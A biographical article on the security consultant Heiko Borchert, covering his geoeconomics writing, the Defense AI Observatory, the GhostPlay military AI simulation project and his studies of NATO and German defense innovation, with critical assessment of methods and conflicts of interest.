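# Heiko Borchert: career, publications and work on military AI

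## Education, consulting firm and work on economic security since 1997

Heiko Borchert is a security and defense consultant who runs his own Swiss advisory firm, Borchert Consulting & Research AG. He also co-directs the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg that studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (defense AI), from maintenance and data analysis to decision support and weapons. The use of defense AI in war is growing, as Russia's war against Ukraine has shown, but NATO's European members have adopted it unevenly, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia.

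The earliest title on AI in Borchert's publication lists is a September 2019 *Defense News* article on jump-starting Europe's work on military AI, written with Christian Brandlhuber, the technology chief of the German AI company 21strategies. By then Borchert had worked on security for more than twenty years, chiefly on arms policy, infrastructure, maritime issues and the security side of trade.

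### Training and the books on networked security

Borchert studied international relations, business administration, economics and law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and earned his doctorate there, according to *Dr. Heiko Borchert*, his profile at the University of Bonn's Center for Advanced Security, Strategic and Integration Studies (CASSIS). *Heiko Borchert*, an entry in Coursalytics' directory of executive education, lists the degree as a Dr. rer. publ., a doctorate in public affairs. "Political scientist" would be too narrow a label for him, given the range of his studies and because his later writing covers company strategy and trade as much as armies.

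Borchert's German-language work of the early 2000s centered on networked security, the idea that governments should plan military and civilian instruments together instead of leaving each to its own department. *Vernetzte Sicherheitspolitik* (Borchert, 2004), a paper that the Austrian defense ministry published in Vienna, examined the political and strategic implications of this new guiding idea. A revised version appeared in *Vernetzte Sicherheit* (2004), an 84-page collection that he edited for the Hamburg publisher Mittler and that opened a series of the same name. Nomos published the fifth volume, *Verstehen, dass die Welt sich verändert hat* ("understanding that the world has changed"; Borchert, 2005), which brought together essays on new risks and the transformation of the intelligence services.

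Borchert and Rummel's article on the newly enlarged European Union of 25 states, *From Segmented to Network-Centric Security Policy in a European Union*, shows most clearly what networking meant in practice. It draws three tasks for the Union from the European Security Strategy, the Union's statement of its security aims: to build the capabilities that the new threats called for, to help stabilize crisis regions with civilian as well as military operations, and to replace a segmented security policy, in which soldiers and civilians work separately, with a networked one. Companies hardly figure in this argument, but they become central to Borchert's work later, when he turns to economics.

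### The consulting firm

Borchert's professional work is usually dated from 1997, the year given in his biography at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). By February 2004 he was running an office that advised businesses and policymakers, and was also director for security and defense at the Düsseldorf Institute for Foreign and Security Policy. The office is now Borchert Consulting & Research AG, which he owns and manages. His biographies describe it as a "boutique," meaning a small specialist firm.

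The firm is small but covers a wide range of subjects. HCSS lists armaments policy and international armaments cooperation, the protection of critical infrastructure, defense exports, defense research, energy and raw-material supply, hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war), maritime security, and geostrategic and geoeconomic risks. The emphasis has changed over time. An older profile, SecurityInformed's *Dr Heiko Borchert*, gives prominence to cyber security, defense biometrics and unmanned vessels, and an undated one, Bruegel's *Heiko Borchert*, includes energy infrastructure, scenario planning and organizational reform. Neither mentions defense exports or geoeconomics. Even the HCSS list does not include AI, which appears in that biography only in connection with the Observatory and his publications.

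Bruegel describes his clients as public and private bodies in Europe. According to ICDS's *Heiko Borchert*, a conference biography from September 2024, his work for some of them included helping to set up consortia for two European Union schemes: Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), in which groups of member states develop military capabilities together, and the Preparatory Action on Defense Research, a trial program through which the Union first paid for joint defense research. The biography also calls him "instrumental" in several export campaigns of major European defense companies, but it is a speaker's profile and names no company or buyer, so it is hard to judge how much he contributed to any one sale. Borchert writes about defense industrial policy and has earned money from the defense industry. This gives him knowledge that a university researcher would struggle to get, but also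 a commercial interest that readers should keep in mind.

### Flow control

Borchert's main contribution to the debate on economic security is a concept he calls flow control, which he set out in *Flow Control Rewrites Globalization* (2019). HEDGE21, a financial advisory service of the Dubai firm Alcazar Capital, published the study for investors. Borchert was then responsible for HEDGE21's strategic assessments, so the study also advertised the service. *Flow Control*, which he wrote with Theodore Karasik, presents the argument in shorter form. Karasik is a specialist on Eurasia and the Middle East who had worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

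The argument belongs to geoeconomics, the use of trade, investment, technology and supply chains to gain political power. It starts from an open international order in which goods, services, data and capital moved freely and people traveled with few restrictions. These "strategic flows" made countries richer and tied them to one another. When the order starts to weaken, governments see these ties as vulnerabilities, both their own and their rivals'. States that want to change the order then have a reason to take control of the flows.

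Borchert and Karasik describe flow control as the will and the capability to exercise three powers over a flow. The first is to define, monitor and enforce the rules under which the flow moves. The second is to decide who enters the corridors it passes through and how freely anyone moves there. The third is to change the flow's volume and direction through what they call enablers, such as infrastructure, transport and technology, which an actor uses for its own ends and denies to competitors.

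Most of this happens in corporate supply chains, because strategic flows travel through them. Borchert and Karasik distinguish four patterns. In downstream competition, a supplier uses its control of a resource, and of the pipelines or ports that bring it to market, against its customers. Russian energy policy was the standard case for decades. In upstream competition, an actor uses a dominant market position against those further up the chain. Midstream competition rewards a central location. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, built large airlines and modern airports and drew air traffic away from European hubs. In lateral competition, a company moves from one industry into another where little infrastructure exists and old business models do not stand in the way. Their example is JD.com, a Chinese retailer that was developing a cargo drone able to carry up to one ton and planned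 more than 180 drone airports in southwest China, to deliver farm produce from Sichuan anywhere in the country within 24 hours. They add that such a network could easily have defense uses.

In the upstream case, China was a key importer of iron ore and also built ships. Vale, the Brazilian mining company, exported the ore and held a substantial share of the world's capacity for carrying it by sea. China closed its harbors to Vale's ships, citing safety. This step used all three powers in the definition, without a tariff or formal sanction: China applied a safety rule, shut the far end of the corridor and withheld an enabler, its ports, from a company competing for the freight. Vale responded by hiring no more Chinese vessels, which took business from the shipping industry of a major customer. Borchert and Karasik do not follow the dispute to its end, so the case shows that a buyer can interrupt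 a flow, but not what the interruption was worth.

Borchert and Karasik examine the "five forces" that the economist Michael Porter used to explain how intense competition is in an industry, and find that all five are changing, mostly to companies' disadvantage. State-owned enterprises increase rivalry because they can take risks for political reward that a private firm would refuse. Newcomers from emerging markets can experiment more easily because fewer business models are established there. Governments that want to diversify their economies encourage local substitutes for imported products and handpick national champions that foreign companies must accept as partners. Buyers gain power through identity politics and disputes over data protection.

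The resulting advice is that investors should ask how much geostrategic risk a company is willing to carry and how it reports that risk. They should also look at who sits on the board, because sanctions increasingly apply to individuals and a former senior official is an obvious target. Any technology that gives a strategic advantage may also come under sanctions, so a company needs a technology plan that allows for losing access to it. Even a co-investor's nationality can become a liability once governments treat trade as a matter of national security.

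This is a useful checklist, and part of the forecast has held up well. In early 2019 Borchert and Karasik expected technology to split into rival spheres in which preferred partners trade mainly with each other, and American export controls on advanced chips for China have since pushed in that direction. The underlying theory is looser, since each pattern rests on only one or two examples, and the examples differ in kind. China's harbor ban was coercion, while the Gulf airlines won passengers with good, conveniently located airports, which is ordinary business. A concept that covers both makes it hard to tell when a government should be alarmed. The claim that one nation's access to a technology effectively locks another nation out is also too strong as a general rule, since many suppliers sell to both sides until somebody stops them.

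### Gulf defense industries

*Flow Control* discusses the Gulf states as airline builders, and Borchert also wrote about them as arms producers. "Sharpening the Falcon's Claws," published in *European Security & Defence* in February 2017, covered the United Arab Emirates' efforts to strengthen its defense. "The Arab Gulf Defense Pivot," a longer article in the journal *Comparative Strategy* (2019), examined defense industrial policy across the Arab Gulf as the region's strategic position changed. Building a domestic arms industry fits the pattern Borchert and Karasik describe in their work on flow control, in which governments diversify their economies and raise national champions. Borchert's 2025 study for the Observatory covered defense AI in the Gulf states.

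### From company risk to economic warfare

The pandemic brought the supply-chain argument to a wider audience. In May 2020 Borchert wrote in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that strategic resilience required a new balance between state and business, and in June he proposed a five-point agenda on supply chains and economic statecraft in *East Asia Forum*. *Storms Ahead* (2021), which Strobl and Borchert compiled for the Austrian bank Raiffeisen Bank International, set out the argument more fully, with contributions from decision-makers and analysts. Its premise is that geoeconomics now sets the conditions for politics and business, so policies, business models and relations between the state and companies have to change with it. Borchert's chapter, "New Geoeconomics: A Primer," broadened the focus from the concept of flow control to geoeconomics as a field.

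*Navigating geoeconomic risks* (Wigell, Christie and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs with Borchert among its five authors, worked toward a monitor of risk and resilience for international business. The risks it covers include financial sanctions, trade embargoes, technology theft backed by a rival state, and anti-competitive practices. A year later, Borchert, Malmberg and Wigell (2023) proposed in *Let Finland and Sweden Champion Transatlantic Economic Security* that the two countries found a center of excellence to join national security with prosperity and innovation. Borchert's author page at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), *Dr. Heiko Borchert*, also lists a study with Tim Rühlig and Valentin Weber of smart ports as a field of geoeconomic action, whose German title calls the ports "toxic door openers."

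Borchert applied the argument to NATO in "Athena's Shield Is Brittle," his chapter in *Economic Warfare in the 21st Century* (2025), edited by Greg Kennedy. He defines economic warfare as synchronizing public and private efforts to combine economic instruments with military capabilities, with the aim of shaping how well a defense ecosystem delivers military power. This ecosystem includes both the armed forces and the companies that equip them. He argues that economic warfare is integral to NATO's core mission and that the alliance has neglected it for too long, and he offers three design principles and six baseline requirements for catching up.

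Borchert's definition of economic warfare is unusual because it focuses on the capacity to produce military force. In the same book, Anna Hillingdon gives the usual definition, in which one state uses embargoes, boycotts, tariffs and sanctions to weaken another's economy and thereby its political and military power. Borchert's wording would cover strengthening one's own suppliers as well as disrupting an enemy's. This focus suits a military alliance better than a general trade war would. Hillingdon also warns that such measures can hurt the side that uses them, open business to neutral countries and sometimes even benefit the target, and Borchert's definition does not remove those risks. NATO imposes no tariffs or sanctions of its own, so its member governments or the European Union, which do, would have to agree before anything could be synchronized.

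In January 2026 he returned to the individual firm with "Your Company Needs a Geoeconomic Moat," written with Mikael Wigell for the magazine *fDI Intelligence*. Investors call a lasting advantage over competitors a moat, and the metaphor implies that companies are responsible for protecting themselves. The main dispute in the field is how much of that responsibility the state should take on, and critics warn that state intervention for economic security can slide into protectionism and inefficiency. Mining Technology's *Strategic capitalism* (2025) accepts that this can happen and argues that governments should intervene to encourage innovation and attract private investment, not to protect incumbents.

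### Roles in December 2026

Borchert directs his consulting firm, is co-director of the Observatory and is a partner in the Economic Security Forum, the geoeconomics consultancy in Helsinki that Wigell founded and leads. He sits on the advisory boards of the journals *Zeitschrift für Aussen- und Sicherheitspolitik*, *Law and Geoeconomics* and *The Defence Horizon Journal*. All of this comes from his most recent biography, at HCSS.

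Older profiles list other affiliations. CASSIS lists him as an associate fellow in Bonn, an expert at HCSS and an adviser to another Helsinki group, the Geostrategic Intelligence Group. The newest publication on that page dates from August 2023. Two undated profiles list further posts: Coursalytics describes him as a senior research fellow at the German Institute for Defense and Strategic Studies, and Bruegel as an associate partner in Wise Pens International, a maritime security consultancy. Of all these posts, only the link with HCSS, which still hosts his biography, appears in the current account of his work.

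## The Defense AI Observatory and the GhostPlay simulation project from 2021

### From a 2019 article to a research group

Borchert came to AI through European defense policy. In May 2019, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands presented a paper with questions about how to boost defense research on AI in Europe. Borchert and Brandlhuber (2019) responded that September in *Jump-starting Europe's work on military artificial intelligence*. They warned that the United States, China and Russia were speeding up their military use of AI and that Europe could fall behind unless its leaders pooled their efforts. They proposed a "data mobility framework," a common set of arrangements to guide work on models and algorithms, data sharing, access to computing power, and testing and training.

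Two years later Borchert and Brandlhuber were both involved in GhostPlay, a German project that took up the last item on this list. It develops AI tactics on a simulated battlefield, and the Observatory is part of it. The money came from dtec.bw, a research center that the two universities of the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) run together. The German government founded dtec.bw in August 2020 as part of its program to revive the economy after Covid-19. The budget set aside €500 million for 2020 to 2024, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Zentrum für Digitalisierungs- und Technologieforschung der Bundeswehr (dtec.bw)* (2023), an evaluation by Germany's science advisory council. In summer 2021 dtec.bw was also added to Germany's spending plan for NextGenerationEU, the European Union's recovery fund.

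Borchert directs the Observatory with Gary Schaal, a political theorist at Helmut Schmidt University, where it is part of the Chair of Political Theory. The Observatory studies how military culture, concepts and organization change when armed forces innovate; what current and future conflicts look like, especially where new technologies are used; and how those technologies change the defense industry. Torben Schütz, who had worked at two German foreign policy institutes, led the research on conflicts. Joseph Verbovszky, who had worked for several defense companies and later earned a doctorate on German "structural pacifism," led the research on the defense industry.

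The funding was always temporary. For 2025 and 2026 the government planned to give dtec.bw another €100 million a year from the European fund if an outside evaluation was favorable. The Wissenschaftsrat supported an extension but thought the sum too large, and it found that many of the center's 68 projects had little to do with security or defense. *Are You REDy?*, a 2026 article about GhostPlay in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, still names dtec.bw and NextGenerationEU as its funders. For the period from 2027, the council advised the defense ministry to settle its goals first and then choose a form of funding, possibly a reformed dtec.bw or a competition open to every German university, so the Observatory's present source of income may not last.

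### "Beware the Hype"

*Beware the Hype* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky 2021), the Observatory's first study, compared the wars in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. It appeared in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it covers only the earlier fighting there. Many analysts had called these wars game changing, mainly because of drones. The wars also differed from the campaigns against insurgents that had occupied Western armies since the Cold War, because they included a war between two states and limited clashes between Turkey and Russia.

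The study counts a new weapon as an innovation only if it comes with changes in concepts or organization that give an army an advantage. It examines each war's political background, parties, operating conditions and main weapons, and finds little that was new. For example, armies had used drones flown from a control center to blind enemy air defenses at the start of an attack, but this followed an established concept in which piloted jets had done the same job.

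Borchert and colleagues warn against drawing lessons from single weapons because military performance depends on what they call a defense ecosystem, meaning the combination of forces, companies, equipment, doctrine and habits that produces it. A drone needs reconnaissance to find its target, communications to relay its data, and often electronic warfare to protect it. In all four wars, the side that connected these parts well did better than the side that added new equipment piecemeal. Local circumstances also mattered. Russia could send threatening text messages to the families of Ukrainian soldiers partly because a Russian company owned one of Ukraine's mobile networks, an advantage that an army copying the method elsewhere would lack.

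Borchert and his co-authors blame part of the hype on "warstreaming," the broadcasting of live pictures from the battlefield. Drones film their own successes, but jamming produces no footage. The study also introduces the term "War as a Service" for one government lending another a complete package of weapons, planning, training and embedded personnel. Turkey was the most proficient user of drones in the four wars, and the study gives it a key role in this form of military aid.

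The argument about integration has held up better than the verdict that little had changed. By 2024, Borchert himself was describing small piloted drones as a serious threat to ground troops in Ukraine. The study was also limited in scope. By its own account, it concentrated on drones, electronic warfare and air defense because those were GhostPlay's subjects.

### Three waves of AI and emergent behavior

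According to the study, none of the four wars gave a glimpse of a battlefield on which people share command with machines. GhostPlay's members work on that possibility. They describe their technology in terms of three waves of AI defined by DARPA, the US military's research agency. First-wave programs follow rules that experts write by hand. Second-wave programs learn patterns from large amounts of data, as an image classifier does. Third-wave programs are supposed to reason in context, taking account of their situation, what an opponent may do next and the consequences of their own actions.

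Yvonne Hofstetter, the founder of 21strategies, told Defense News in 2023 that third-wave algorithms make more "human-like" decisions, including surprising ones, while second-wave systems mostly speed up or improve what people already do. In *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) call the third wave "tactical AI" and write that in the future the AI will be the commander. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of a human in the loop, under which a person must take part in or approve a machine's decision. Hofstetter and Verbovszky interviewed ten officers about the Bundeswehr's moral code, which requires soldiers to judge for themselves whether an order is lawful. One officer said that winning at machine speed means taking the human out, and that the idea always causes horror.

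The label "third wave" deserves some caution because GhostPlay relies on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. This is still learning from data, even if the data come from the program's own simulated experience. The resulting behavior might justify the label, but experiments would have to show that.

GhostPlay's developers look for emergent behavior, which is unscripted and which agents develop by interacting with their surroundings. In a simulation described in *Are You REDy?*, small drones faced a target they could not attack without too many losses. They learned to call in a heavier missile and continue once it had cleared the way. The article compares this to killer whales and dolphins hunting salmon together, and adds that it is too early to know whether such cooperation would work in combat.

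### How GhostPlay works

The simulation is set in a copy of a real place. For its study of drones and helicopters, the team chose part of Franconia, in northern Bavaria, as typical of Central Europe. It combined elevation data with building records and laser measurements to a resolution of up to ten centimeters, then added artificial vegetation, daylight and weather. Largely automatic software can prepare a new area in one or two weeks. The team also models weapons and sensors, using only unclassified information. Hofstetter told Defense News that old East German military handbooks had been useful for understanding Russian tactics.

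Attackers and defenders then fight repeatedly in this copy. Each agent sees only part of the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward based on how well the action serves the mission. It gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. When one side finds a tactic that works, the other trains until it can counter it, and the first side then has to improve. The project calls this counterplay. The agents don't need a central commander, because each one also learns when helping its teammates is useful.

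The aim is a policy that an opponent cannot exploit. In game theory terms, let V(b, r) be the defender's chance of success when the defender follows policy b and the attacker follows policy r. The defender wants the b with the highest worst-case V(b, r) across every possible r. No training program can try every r. It can only test a policy against the opponents it has found so far, so a cleverer opponent may still exist.

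Counterplay is meant to solve an old problem in military exercises: their planners also decide how the enemy behaves. *Are You REDy?* describes Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. The general who played the enemy used unconventional tactics to win major victories in the opening hours. The command in charge then restarted the exercise and restricted what he could do.

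A learning opponent is harder to restrict in this way, and analysts don't have to write its every move by hand. Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal go further in their 2024 paper on the project, *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("success needs tactics"), claiming that results no longer depend on analysts' possibly biased assessments because the computer calculates individual scenarios and adds them up. Counterplay removes one source of bias, but others remain because people still choose the terrain, estimate how well a sensor sees through fog and decide what earns a reward.

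### The simulated Gepard

The first experiment with published results concerned air defense. *Free jazz on the battlefield* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The Bundeswehr had retired the Gepard, but Ukraine was using it against Russian missiles and drones, and Germany had sent 46 by August 2023. The project trained the gun's fire control against Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, two types of Russian attack helicopter and swarms of small drones.

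According to Defense News, the simulated gun learned to rank threats by urgency. It fired at armed aircraft before loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before diving on a target. It chose which sensors to use and decided whether it had to destroy a target or only disable it. When radar showed a swarm as a single cloud, the gun thinned the swarm until it could track individual drones, and it could break off to meet a more urgent threat from another direction. The 2022 paper describes the results as preliminary and says that such software could significantly raise both the Gepard's hit rate and its chance of survival.

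The paper appeared in a volume of research from dtec.bw projects, and the university library marks it as peer-reviewed. It is interesting because an old weapon seemed to improve through software alone. Borchert told Defense News that researchers had begun to consider moving the decision logic into existing equipment.

### Wild Hornets

The second experiment, Wild Hornets, was for the German Army's development office, which had been working since 2022 on ideas for small drones that fly ahead of helicopters. The office asked GhostPlay what AI could add when such drones face a capable air defense. It supplied four scenarios, specified the range and sensors of both sides, and set the goals, but left the AI to work out how to reach them. In the basic scenario, four attack helicopters and three transport helicopters supported a mission against a valuable target behind several short-range air defense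 guns modeled on the Gepard.

Professional pilots from Orqa, a Croatian drone maker, flew in the simulation so that the developers could test how it represented small, agile drones.

After more than 1.2 million simulation runs, Borchert and colleagues concluded that large numbers of drones alone are not enough to defeat an intelligent air defense. A swarm of 12 to 16 drones that could coordinate, dividing tasks among themselves and reassigning them as the situation changed, was more likely to complete its mission than a swarm of 100 that could not. The paper does not give either swarm's success rate.

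*His hands can't hit what his eyes can't see* (Borchert and Brandlhuber, 2024) is the longer study of Wild Hornets. *Are You REDy?* summarizes its main findings and gives more figures, reporting a total of about 1.8 million runs over three and a half weeks on a cluster of 200 computing nodes. The results most relevant to coordination follow.

| Simulated attackers | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Current drones on conventional flight paths | Succeeded in about 1 of 10 cases |
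| Swarm with improved flying but no collaborative coordination, against an automated Gepard | Succeeded in 4 of 10 missions |
| Swarm with collaborative coordination, against an automated Gepard | Succeeded in 8 of 10 missions |

Against a Gepard with a human operator, coordination also cut the number of drones needed by almost half. AI helped defenders too. With AI support, the guns destroyed conventional swarms of up to 40 drones in around 60 percent of scenarios. *Are You REDy?* says that overwhelming such a defense is "almost impossible" for these swarms, but the 60 percent figure is not enough to support that claim without an account of the remaining cases.

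These experiments are more useful for comparisons than for predictions. When two swarms fight the same simulated defense and only one coordinates, the difference in their results is some evidence of how coordination matters, at least under the model's assumptions. The success rates depend on how well the model matches real guns, sensors and weather, and more runs cannot correct a poor match. A rate measured over 10,000 independent runs has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, but if the simulated radar detects too little, that error affects every run. Some of the findings also depend on flight abilities that, according to the 2024 paper, drones of this class were not yet publicly known to have.

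On May 2, 2024, the team used parts of the tactics to fly real drones before an audience at a Bundeswehr innovation day in Erding, near Munich. The paper describes the demonstration as successful but does not report the number of aircraft, a success rate or any opposing air defense. The flight shows that software trained in the simulation can steer a real swarm, but it does not test whether the swarm would get past a real air-defense gun.

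### Later work and outside judgments

Most evidence of use by the Bundeswehr comes from the project itself. The 2024 paper reports that the team had built its simulated enemy air defense into ongoing work on two European programs, for a future combat aircraft and a future tank. It also says that unnamed military experts found the tactics realistic and promising, but does not explain how they judged them. Two years later, *Are You REDy?* urged the Bundeswehr to invite its allies to test their plans in the simulation. Neither paper reports that an operational unit has adopted the tactics.

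*Are You REDy?* also cites the war in Ukraine as support, saying that GhostPlay demonstrated collaborative coordination two years before observers first saw it on the battlefield, in Russia's V2U drones. The field report it quotes describes those drones as "partially swarm-capable," with each one processing information locally and remaining aware of its neighbors. This makes the general direction of the research look sensible, but it does not confirm that coordination doubles a swarm's success rate.

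In May 2025 the marine electronics company Atlas Elektronik announced that it would lead GhostPlay@SEA, a naval follow-on that dtec.bw also funds. Rozouvan's *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project* lists 21strategies, the sensor maker Hensoldt, a Rheinmetall company and a NATO center for operations in shallow waters among the partners. The consortium plans to try its tactics on real hardware.

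The first naval study appeared the same month. In *Thinking before sinking*, Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack (2025) simulated a frigate escorting a tanker past hostile fast attack craft. Livsey (2025) reviewed it in detail, under the same title, for the British journal *The Naval Review*. He welcomed a team that was trying to make combat AI work instead of speculating about it. He took seriously the study's conclusion that coordination has value beyond massed firepower, and noted that both sides' tactics improved over the simulation runs.

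Livsey's objections concern realism. The frigate had no missiles, so competent attackers would certainly have defeated it. Instead, one boat with missiles that could reach 150 miles came close enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. He wrote that most runs would have earned a student of naval warfare a firm fail, and he thought the team needed a warfare officer or weapons engineer. He still expected better models and more runs to bring progress. A learning opponent is useful for testing plans only if it learns to fight well, and here both sides improved against each other but remained poor by a naval professional's standards.

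### Borchert's two roles

Borchert took part in GhostPlay as co-director of the Observatory and through his firm, which was a partner in the project. According to *Hensoldt Simulates Defence Systems of the Future* (2021), a company announcement on ASDNews, Borchert Consulting & Research was responsible for developing strategy, concepts and scenarios. Defense News lists the firm among the project's leaders. In the naval follow-on, the firm analyzes conflicts and develops scenarios for assessing military requirements. None of these accounts includes the firm's earnings from the work.

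The Observatory's studies state that the group is an integral part of GhostPlay and that dtec.bw funds it, but they disclose less about Borchert's firm. *Beware the Hype* mentions that he runs a consulting boutique but does not name it or say that it is part of the project. The Wild Hornets paper identifies him only as the Observatory's co-director, although it gives Brandlhuber's post at 21strategies. By contrast, Hofstetter's biography in her study with Verbovszky gives both her position at 21strategies and her role in GhostPlay.

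The partners announced the firm's role in 2021, and the trade press reported it. People who carry out a research project often write up its results, but that overlap affects how to read some of the papers. The Wild Hornets paper says that GhostPlay has achieved a unique position and mentions a pending application to extend the project through 2026. *Are You REDy?* warns defense planners not to fall for contractors' promises and recommends GhostPlay's simulation as a cheaper place to test them. Borchert sits on the advisory board of the journal that published the paper.

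*Master and Servant* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky 2023), also from the Observatory, assesses defense AI more widely, including Germany's efforts. The possible conflict of interest is less direct here because the paper covers a whole country's policy, not the project's software. Still, a judgment that the Bundeswehr should invest more in simulation or tactical AI would favor a field in which Borchert's firm works. If each paper named the firm as a GhostPlay partner, readers could take that into account.

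## Studies of innovation in NATO and the German armed forces, 2022 and 2023

Borchert next wrote two studies with Schütz and Verbovszky on what keeps armed forces from making good use of new technology. One covers NATO as a whole, and the other covers Germany in much more detail.

### NATO and "Adaptive Portfolio"

"Adaptive Portfolio: Catalysing NATO's Performance Through Innovation" (2022) was the final report of a project at GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, to support NATO's work on defense innovation. Borchert was its lead author. The project began in fall 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to GLOBSEC's account of a Washington briefing, *Future Security & Defence Council* (2022).

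*Beware the Hype* argues that new technology achieves little unless organization and concepts change with it, and the report applies this argument to NATO as a whole. GLOBSEC's *Future Security & Defence Council*, written after briefings in Prague and Bratislava, says NATO also needs to know what an innovation should deliver. It calls the economy NATO's Achilles' heel, because most members neglected economic power while the United States took care of it.

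GLOBSEC's *FSDC Dinner Briefing in Berlin* makes five proposals. NATO should base defense innovation on economic security, make clear what kind of innovation it wants, build a resilient network to produce it, give soldiers results they can use, and change its working methods so that support lasts. The first brings Borchert's earlier work on economic security into defense planning. The others are sensible, but so broad that it is hard to tell whether NATO has carried them out.

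The alliance has moved in this direction. In an action plan that its leaders endorsed on June 25, 2025, NATO (2025) acknowledged that it must do more to get new products to its forces. A year later, NATO (2026) named delivery "at speed and at scale" as its focus. However, NATO was already working on innovation when GLOBSEC's project began, so the report may have had little influence on these steps.

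### How the German study was made

For *Master and Servant*, Borchert and colleagues read official documents and trade publications and interviewed more than a dozen senior experts from the Bundeswehr and industry between March 2022 and March 2023. The university library lists the study as peer-reviewed. A later version became a chapter in the Observatory's comparison of 25 countries.

The interviewees are anonymous. This probably made them more candid, but readers cannot tell how many of them shared a view. Much of the study's account of the air force's AI projects and organization, for instance, cites a single interview from March 25, 2022. The authors also chose the more than a dozen projects they describe to show the variety of German work, so their finding that most projects concern command and reconnaissance partly reflects that selection.

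GhostPlay is on the list, and this time the study names Borchert's firm among the project's partners, though not in his biography.

The "master" in the title is the status quo, which consists of a political culture marked by concern about the acceptance of military power, procedures designed for peacetime, and three decades of neglect. Officers who want to prepare for a different kind of war have to fit their plans into these arrangements. The "servant" is AI, which German officials regard as a tool that must remain subordinate to people.

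### Structural pacifism

The argument starts with what Verbovszky, in his doctoral thesis, called structural pacifism, a political pattern in which German security decision-makers care more about whether a policy fits the country's peaceful postwar identity than about whether it works. That identity rests on lessons from the Nazi period, such as "never again war," "never again alone" and "never again Auschwitz," which can conflict. If allies ask Germany to help stop a mass killing by force, the first lesson is a reason to refuse and the other two are reasons to join in.

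The pacifism is "structural" because the decision process reinforces it. Several ministries, the coalition parties and small groups in parliament influence decisions. The foreign ministry leads on deployments, while the finance ministry and a parliamentary committee manage the defense budget. Before a committee meets, officials therefore design proposals that everyone can accept. This process can produce cautious policies even if no one involved is a pacifist.

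Borchert and colleagues see similar caution in German attitudes to technology. The government's 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 update do not discuss defense. A 2019 defense ministry concept paper does, but it states that the Bundeswehr does not drive AI innovation and will largely adapt civilian products.

Lack of money could explain some of the same facts. The navy was so short of funds that it removed advanced technology from its ships. The study mentions this and also cites political neglect as a cause, but it does not separate the effects of culture from those of tight budgets. The difference matters for any forecast because political culture usually changes more slowly than a budget, which a government can raise within a year.

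### Protection, human control and small steps

The study traces three habits to this background. One is a preference for protecting German troops over striking the enemy. One person interviewed said the purpose of defense AI was "humanitarian precision," a phrase that makes speed on the battlefield acceptable to a society that dislikes risk. Many projects aim to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, partly because this work causes little political controversy. Systems in use include Preview, which analyzes public sources with more than 60 indicators to warn the defense ministry of crises, and a radar warning receiver that helps protect helicopters.

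Most of the projects in the study reflect a preference for protection, but some involve AI in weapons. The air force's IRIS-T missile uses intelligent image processing to tell its target from decoys, and the planned European combat aircraft system is meant to use AI to find targets and aim weapons.

Another habit is to insist that a human must always remain in the loop. According to the study, leading officers nearly always discuss this principle in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, which narrows the debate to one application. This criticism is fair. Human approval is a minor burden when software sorts spare parts or flags a suspicious ship, but it becomes a serious constraint when a gun has to stop a swarm of drones within seconds, and the slogan is too general to help with that case.

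The Bundeswehr also adds AI in small steps, usually as one function within a large procurement project. This avoids disruption but makes it hard to tell what the AI contributes or costs. A planning rule makes the problem worse by requiring officers to describe the capability they need without naming a technology. The rule is meant to keep options open, but planners who know little about AI are unlikely to write requirements that only AI could meet.

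The military services also moved at different speeds. The army published a full position paper on AI in 2019, while the air force had one desk officer in charge of the subject. While people in the services waited to see what the ministry would do, they built what the study calls "local kingdoms," with too little exchange between them.

### What Germany spent on defense AI

Borchert and colleagues estimate that the defense ministry spent about €50 million a year on AI software. They based the figure on the budgets for separate projects, most of which are not public.

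| Item | Amount per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the Bundeswehr's special fund | Low single-digit millions | Authors' guess, from a €16 million budget line that also covers navigation |
| Three projects at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg | €5–7.5 million | €20–30 million over four years |
| MissionLab at the Bundeswehr university in Munich | About €5 million | About €20 million in total |
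| AI for the Next Generation Weapon System, part of the European combat aircraft program | Low double-digit millions | Authors' guess |
| Projects unknown to the authors | Not stated | Reserve |

The authors call the result a rough estimate. If "low single-digit" in the table means €1–4 million and "low double-digit" means €10–30 million, the named items add up to between €21 million and about €47 million, and the reserve would have to supply between €3 million and €29 million. The Hamburg projects include GhostPlay itself and a diagnostic system for the International Space Station, which is not obviously defense work. The estimate supports only the conclusion that Germany was spending tens of millions of euros a year on AI software.

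The law on the special fund, a €100 billion program that Germany created after Russia's invasion, earmarks €422 million for research, development and AI. This amount is not comparable with the AI spending figure above because it also covers digital infrastructure and other research, and because the fund was planned to run for five years, which makes about €84 million a year. The regular budget for defense research and technology fell by almost €200 million in 2023, to around €330 million.

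### The diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Germany now has far more money for defense, which removes much of the shortage that the study described. Modern Ghana's *Germany Unveils First-Ever Military Strategy for the Bundeswehr* puts the 2026 defense budget at a record €108 billion, including special funds. This total does not show how much goes to AI software, so it cannot be used to update the €50 million estimate.

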